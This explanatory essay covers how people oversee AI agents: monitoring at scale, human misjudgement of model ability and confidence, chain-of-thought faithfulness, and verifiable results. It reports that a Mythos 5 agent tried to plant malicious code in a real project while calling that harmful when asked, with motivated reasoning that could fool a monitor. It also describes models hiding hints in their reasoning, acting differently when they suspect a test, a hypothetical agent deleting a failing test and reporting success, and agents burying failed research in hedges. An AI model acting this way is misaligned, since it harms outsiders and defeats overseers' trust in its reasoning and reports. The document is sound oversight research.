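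Close supervision is hard at this scale. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news article on the same figures, reports that by mid-October more than two-thirds of OpenAI's researchers ran at least four agents at once, and over 10% ran at least 16. The agents' combined daily working time per researcher had risen from 0.5 to 5.7 eight-hour days, or about 46 hours. A researcher who spent a full eight-hour day reviewing that work would have about ten minutes for each hour of it. Researchers therefore have to choose what to check. They still think they are better than the agents at deciding which ideas are worth pursuing and at judging the quality of code, data and scientific writing.

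OpenAI is an unusual workplace, where the median researcher uses $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices. The company warns that its success rates depend on which tasks staff hand over to agents, and that this may change as the models improve.

People use software to search agent transcripts for problems when there are too many to read. In July 2026, agents in a cybersecurity test by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) acted against real people and organisations outside the test. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that AISI then scanned about 40,000 transcripts of earlier tests for similar behaviour. The transcripts contained nearly four million messages, which would take one person more than five working years to read at ten seconds each. AISI is also adding real-time monitoring. Several organisations had similar incidents, and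 Ciaran Martin, the first head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American in *AI agents went rogue again* that the causes differed but "the common failure was that they weren't being monitored."

The monitor is often another language model that reads what the agent writes, so it can catch a bad plan only if the agent's text reveals one.

### How people predict what a model can do

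Operators cannot test a model on every task they might give it, so they guess whether it can do a new task by generalising from the answers they have seen. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 18,972 examples of people doing this. Each participant estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how a model had answered a different question, and could then revise the estimate. The questions came from 79 sets of test tasks, on subjects including law, mathematics and logic puzzles, and participants did not know which model they were judging.

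For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing the model's answer to one didn't change anyone's estimate of how it would do on the other. When people did revise their estimates, they did so fairly regularly, in ways that let BERT, a small language model, learn to predict which pairs would lead to a revision. BERT predicted that people would revise their estimates 46% of the time after a wrong answer and 32% of the time after a right one. People expect a model that fails an easy question to do worse on hard ones too, but a correct answer to an easy question raises their expectations little.

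These habits work better with human experts than with language models. Someone who can work out a household's marginal propensity to consume can nearly always do arithmetic, but Llama 2 70B answered a question about this correctly and then got a short sum wrong. It also kept track of players swapping positions in one football match but lost track in another that was almost identical.

A more capable model can therefore give worse results in use. In an example adapted from Vafa and colleagues, one model can do only arithmetic, while a second can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. An operator who understands the first model uses it for arithmetic, and all its answers are correct. The operator then sees the second model solve a hard calculus problem, assumes that it can do all of mathematics, and uses it equally for all three subjects, so a third of its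 answers are wrong.

Vafa and colleagues looked for this effect in eight models, from the 7-billion-parameter Alpaca to GPT-4. They scored how well people's expectations matched each model's actual answers, and varied how much an unexpected error counted. GPT-4 scored highest of the eight, at 0.569, for an operator who uses a model whenever it seems more than 50% likely to be right, but lowest, at 0.379, for an operator who requires 99%.

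The second result is weaker than it sounds. All eight models scored between 0.379 and 0.392 at the 99% threshold, so GPT-4 came last by a very small margin. At that threshold, the score mostly reflects how much people doubt that a model can answer the questions it gets wrong, and they had about equally little doubt with every model. Also, no participant chose tasks for GPT-4, so the study used BERT's predictions of people's expectations. The study gives good evidence that people generalise in ways that don't fit language models, but little that better models make the problem worse.

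### Longer explanations and misplaced confidence

People also judge a model by how it explains an answer. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) compared these judgements with the model's internal confidence, the probability the network assigns to its own answer, which users normally don't see. In the first experiment, 122 people read a model's answers and explanations and estimated how likely each answer was to be right.

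The table shows how often a right answer received a higher rating than a wrong one. Guessing would give 50%.

| Model | Questions | Model's internal confidence | People who read its explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Multiple choice, academic and professional | 75% | 59% |
| PaLM 2 | Multiple choice, academic and professional | 75% | 60% |
| GPT-4o mini | Trivia with short answers | 78% | 59% |

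The networks contained useful information about when they were likely to be wrong, but very little of it reached the reader. People also overestimated how often the models were right on the multiple-choice questions, partly because the researchers deliberately included many on which the models were unsure. GPT-3.5 answered only about 55% correctly and PaLM 2 about 50%, so anyone who expected a model's usual accuracy would have looked overconfident. This does not affect the figures in the table, which depend only on which answers people rated higher.

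In a second experiment, with 179 people, explanations began with "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure". They were long (a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model), short (24 to 34 words) or a single sentence of about nine words. People gave lower ratings to less certain answers, and higher ratings to long explanations than to the two shorter kinds. But the extra length did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones, which they did 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% with the single sentence, no real difference.

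The researchers then kept only the ratings where the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence, to simulate a model whose wording reflects its uncertainty. People's ratings followed the model's accuracy more closely, but their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate, because they knew which of the model's answers to doubt but didn't have better ones. An operator who could look something up or ask a colleague might have gained more.

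Seeing a model's answer can also make people more confident. *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025) reports an experiment in which 1,364 people answered questions before and after seeing a model's answer. Among those who also saw the model's stated confidence, accuracy rose from 62.4% to 69.9%, while their own confidence rose from 68.5% to 84.5%, about twice the gain in accuracy.

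Steyvers and Kumar (2024), in *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, describe one way people can judge an AI without being told the right answers, which is to test it on cases where they are sure of their own answer and then decide how far to trust it elsewhere. Operators cannot do this when an agent does work that they cannot do at all. The method is also risky with language models, because success on the familiar part of a job may be a poor guide to performance on the rest.

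### Quiz players who could silence their AI teammates

Experts who get quick feedback do much better. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) ran two trivia tournaments for 23 experienced players in nine teams. For each game, a team chose two AI agents from a pool that eventually grew to 16. Other competitors had built the agents from models including GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Command-R. The players knew the agents only by nicknames such as Magicarp and had to learn each agent's strengths by watching it.

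The players made two kinds of decision about relying on the AIs. In the first part of each round, anyone, including the AIs, could interrupt a question to answer it, and a wrong interruption lost points. Teams could mute an AI for the rest of the game, so they had to decide whether to let it interrupt before seeing what it would say. One team muted an AI after it interrupted a question about a man in a multicoloured top hat to answer "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence, when the correct answer was Christ.

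Muting the AI helped eight of the nine teams, which achieved 79% of the gain possible with perfect foresight. But only 9% of mutes came at the best moment, and 73% came too late, often after the AI had already lost points. These gains are estimates, because nobody knows what a person would have answered if the AI had been muted.

In the second part, the team agreed on an answer, saw its two AIs' answers, explanations and confidence scores, and then made a final choice.

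| Answer | Share correct |
|---|---|
| Team's first answer | 42.8% |
| One of its AIs, chosen at random | 59.4% |
| Better of its two AIs on each question | 77.6% |
| Team's final answer | 81.7% |

The teams therefore did better than they would have by always choosing correctly between their AIs, whereas most of the human-AI teams that Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed did worse than their stronger member. It helped that the players knew the subject and quickly learned whether they had been right, and that the organisers had asked for questions on which people and AIs would have different weaknesses. Teams also improved with practice. When their AIs disagreed, they picked the right one 27% of the time at first and 75% by the end.

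The players made little use of the AIs' explanations and confidence scores. When they revised an answer, they relied on agreement between AIs in 55% of cases, their own knowledge in 35%, an explanation in 4% and a confidence score in 2%. Ignoring the scores was sensible, because decisions based on them were right only 52% of the time and a score of 90% did not mean the same thing from one agent to another.

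Agreement was a better guide, but it could mislead. When one AI repeated a team's wrong answer and the other gave the right one, the team failed to adopt the right answer 64.5% of the time. Two agents may also agree because they run on the same model, in which case the second opinion adds little.

Gor and colleagues also compared features of the explanations. Coherent reasoning and a good grasp of the question were the best signs of a right answer, but players tended to choose explanations with surface features such as quotations. References to specific clues in the question were associated with both right answers and players' choices. Players can check such references in seconds, which fits earlier experiments in which explanations helped when the operator had something to check them against. However, the study did not vary the explanations experimentally, so agents that cited clues may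 have been better agents overall.

### The computation, the written reasoning and the report

When a language-model agent explains itself, its operator reads either its written reasoning or its report. The written reasoning, also called the chain of thought, is text that the model produces before it answers or acts and takes as input as it continues. The report is what the model tells the user afterwards. Neither text is the computation, the arithmetic inside the network that produced the action.

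Suppose a programmer asks an agent to fix a program that fails one of its tests, and the agent deletes the test. The agent's computation consists of billions of multiplications that nobody can follow, but it might write in its reasoning that removing the test is the quickest solution. It might then report that all tests now pass, which is true but badly misleading. A programmer who could see the reasoning would notice the problem at once, while one who saw only the report would have to inspect the code. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) studies this kind of divergence between written reasoning and the visible answer in models that anyone can download.

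Written reasoning has an advantage over the post hoc explanations that Rudin criticised because it comes before the decision and can influence it. Researchers call it faithful if the steps it describes are the ones that led to the answer. *Lie to Me* (2026) outlines an early way of testing this on Claude models, in which researchers cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes or rephrased it. If the answer stays the same when half the reasoning is missing, the missing half probably did not produce it. The results depended on the task as well as the model, so a developer cannot measure a model's faithfulness once and assume the result holds for every task.

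In another test, a researcher asks a model a multiple-choice question, then asks it again with a hint that the answer is B. If the model switches to B, the hint must have influenced it, and an honest account of its reasoning would mention the hint. Anthropic used this method in *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) and found that its models often used a hint without mentioning it in their reasoning. An operator who read that reasoning would have seen a plausible argument for B, but not that the hint had influenced the answer.

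Models can also give unfaithful explanations when no artificial hint has been planted. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for contradictions in answers to ordinary questions. If a model argues that river A is longer than river B, and in a separate conversation argues that B is longer than A, at least one argument cannot be the real reason for its answer. The models sometimes produced such pairs, with different supporting arguments each time. Models trained to think at length before answering did better than others, but not perfectly.

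In a 2025 post, *CoT may be highly informative despite "unfaithfulness"*, the evaluation organisation METR makes a good case that written reasoning is still useful. A model can follow a simple hint without writing anything down, so the hint's absence from the text is unsurprising. But the model needs the text as working memory for a task with many steps, just as a person would find it hard to plan a complicated fraud without notes. If this is right, written reasoning is more reliable about the elaborate plans a supervisor would most want to catch than about small influences on easy answers.

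*Lie to Me* also cites a comparison in which three reasoning models, QwQ-32B, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and DeepSeek-R1, were substantially more faithful than the older, ordinary kind of language model. The comparison used only one type of hint, in which the user suggests an answer, and all three reasoning models are now old. The paper also distinguishes faithfulness from monitorability, which is how easily a reader can detect what matters from the text. A model can write nothing false and still be hard to monitor if it leaves out the decisive factor.

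### A model that called an attack harmful and carried it out

While investigating its July incident, AISI tested whether an agent's answers about an action predict what it will do. The agent ran on Mythos 5, an Anthropic model available only to invited organisations. AISI had given it internet access and turned off its cybersecurity filters to measure its full ability, so the conditions differed from normal use. The agent had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. When that proved difficult, it tried to get malicious code into a software project run by real people unconnected to the test. The project's maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

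In its written reasoning, the agent had treated these people as part of the simulation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, asked whether it would have stopped if it had known they were real. They inserted up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real, unrelated person into the summary of past work that the agent was using as its memory just before the attack. With each edited summary, they either let the agent carry on with its task, using simulated tools that could not affect anyone, or asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the test.

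After about four additions, the model usually answered that an attack would be outside the test and would harm a real person. With all 16 additions, it still attacked every time it continued the task. Five other models, Anthropic's Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, also attacked frequently in situations where, when asked, they called the attack harmful. The size of this gap between the models' answers and their actions depends on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in only three models.

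Asking questions is probably the most natural way to build a mental model of an agent that can talk. An operator who asked Mythos 5 whether it would be wrong to attack a particular person would have been correctly told that it would be, and would have wrongly concluded that the model would not do it. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that the model's training in good conduct may carry over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks, though they could not test this without details of the training.

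The agents' written reasoning was only a partial warning of an attack. Depending on the model, between 11% and 57% of the runs that ended in an attack contained explicit thought about harm to real people or systems. When Mythos 5 explained why it took the maintainer for a simulation, its arguments were often poor. For instance, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project included a file of instructions for AI coding assistants, although many human programmers keep such files. The researchers listed 15 types of clearly invalid argument, all of which favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was not real, and they call this motivated reasoning.

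A monitor that reads an agent's reasoning may accept a calm explanation that the target is simulated, so such an explanation is worse for the monitor than none. Anthropic thinks its own monitor would probably have missed the incident for this reason.

Other results from the same incident show that what an agent reads in its notes can change what it does. After Järviniemi and colleagues added a section to the edited summary telling Mythos 5 not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026) describes similar experiments by Anthropic. When the researchers added a warning to the notes before the attack began, saying that the plan could harm real people, the agent started the attack in 13% of runs instead of 83%. Once an attack was under way, the agent abandoned it in 2% of runs, or in 5% if the researchers inserted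 evidence that the people were real.

An explicit prohibition or an early warning therefore worked far better than facts from which the agent had to draw its own conclusion halfway through a run. Even so, a rule that fails in 12% of runs should not be an operator's only safeguard.

Newer models may already behave better. Opus 5.5 did not attack in the runs that the researchers analysed. But it wrote more often in its reasoning that its conduct might be being tested, and models that write this tend not to attack. The researchers therefore think it may have behaved better partly because it recognised the test. They left GPT-6 Astra out of this experiment because it recognised the simulation too often. An operator can't be sure that a model that recognises tests would act the same way when nothing suggests one.

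### When agents report on their own research

An agent's final report can mislead without any attack or concealed plan. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a test in which researchers gave agents the central questions of two unpublished AI papers, six days, and thousands of dollars for computing. The agents had to carry out a whole study and write it up. The papers' own authors reviewed the results and rejected both. The main agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and scored 2 and 1 out of 6, according to R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment*.

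The agents had also asked software to review their drafts, and those reviews raised many of the problems that the human reviewers later found. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats rather than changing the research. They gave the most weight to the most lenient review tool and cited its verdict in their final reports. One human reviewer found the prose so "dense and heavily hedged" that it was hard to tell what the agent had done. So a report can also mislead by hiding a failed experiment among qualifications that are each true.

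Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers knew that a machine had written what they were reading, and they may have preferred their own approach. They had also spent months working on the same questions, which made them unusually qualified to judge it, whereas most operators who receive such a report would have to take much of it on trust.

### Checking the result instead of understanding the machine

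For some work, nobody needs to trust the agent's reasoning or its report. On 24 November 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, a famous problem about polytopes, which are flat-sided shapes in any number of dimensions. The diameter of a polytope is the largest number of edges needed to get from one corner to another by the shortest route. An ordinary cube has six faces and a diameter of 3, and a *d*-dimensional cube has 2*d* faces and a diameter of *d*.

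The conjecture was that some polynomial in *d* and *n*, such as *n*² or *dn*³, is always at least as large as Δ(*d*, *n*), the largest diameter of any polytope with *d* dimensions and *n* faces. Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False*, recalls running an open online collaboration in 2010 that tried to prove or disprove it. The disproof constructs polytopes with 2*d* faces, as many as a *d*-dimensional cube has, whose diameters exceed any such polynomial bound.

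Very little is known about how OpenAI's model found its counterexamples to the polynomial Hirsch conjecture. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint*, notes that OpenAI did not name the model or disclose the computing time, the instructions it received or how much people steered it. Mathematicians can still accept the result because it comes with a version for Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof against the rules of logic. In an expert's blog post, *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, Huiberts writes "I have not looked at the proof" but believes the result because of the Lean certificate. The post also gives the dimension of the smallest counterexample, a number with about 10¹⁹ digits, but this claim came from an AI without a certificate, and Huiberts introduces it with "The robot tells me".

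A person still has to confirm that the Lean statement means the same as the original conjecture. That takes expertise, but much less work than checking 57 pages. The certificate also does not explain why the result is true. OpenAI's *model disproves discrete geometry conjecture* reports that after an OpenAI model disproved an older conjecture about distances between points, outside mathematicians checked the proof and wrote a companion paper to explain the argument. They wanted to understand the mathematics, which is different from understanding the model that produced the proof.

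Other results are even easier to check. Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* describes a counterexample to another famous conjecture, short enough to fit in one social media post. The counterexample is a formula with two properties that were supposed to be incompatible. Anyone who knows the necessary algebra can verify both, whether a person or a program found the formula. Similarly, it is much easier to check that 83 × 97 = 8,051 than to find those two factors.

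How far this approach extends depends on the work:

| Work | How people can check it | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | A proof checker tests every step | A formal statement that differs from the intended one |
| Counterexample, or solution to an equation | Substitute it and calculate | Very little |
| Software with a precise specification | Run tests, or prove that it meets the specification | Anything the specification leaves out |
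| Open-ended research | Experts read it and repeat parts of it | Poor choices that leave no trace in the report |
| Treatment advice | A trial with many patients | Whether one recommendation was right |

The method works well when people can state in advance exactly what counts as success, and when checking the result takes much less effort than doing the task. Much of the work that operators hand to agents meets neither condition. Tests of new code can show whether it gives the right output but not whether anyone will be able to maintain it, and nobody can write a test for whether a research question was worth asking.

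Even an exact check covers only the result. In AISI's incident, it was easy to verify whether the agent had retrieved the protected data, but the danger lay in how it went about the task. Nobody needs to predict how a machine will search for a proof if the search cannot affect anything else, but an agent that can send messages and change other people's software can do harm before it produces a result to check. AISI (2026) concludes that its test environments must prevent harm whether or not a model behaves as expected. For an operator with an ordinary agent, this means deciding which accounts, files and networks the agent can reach before it starts work.
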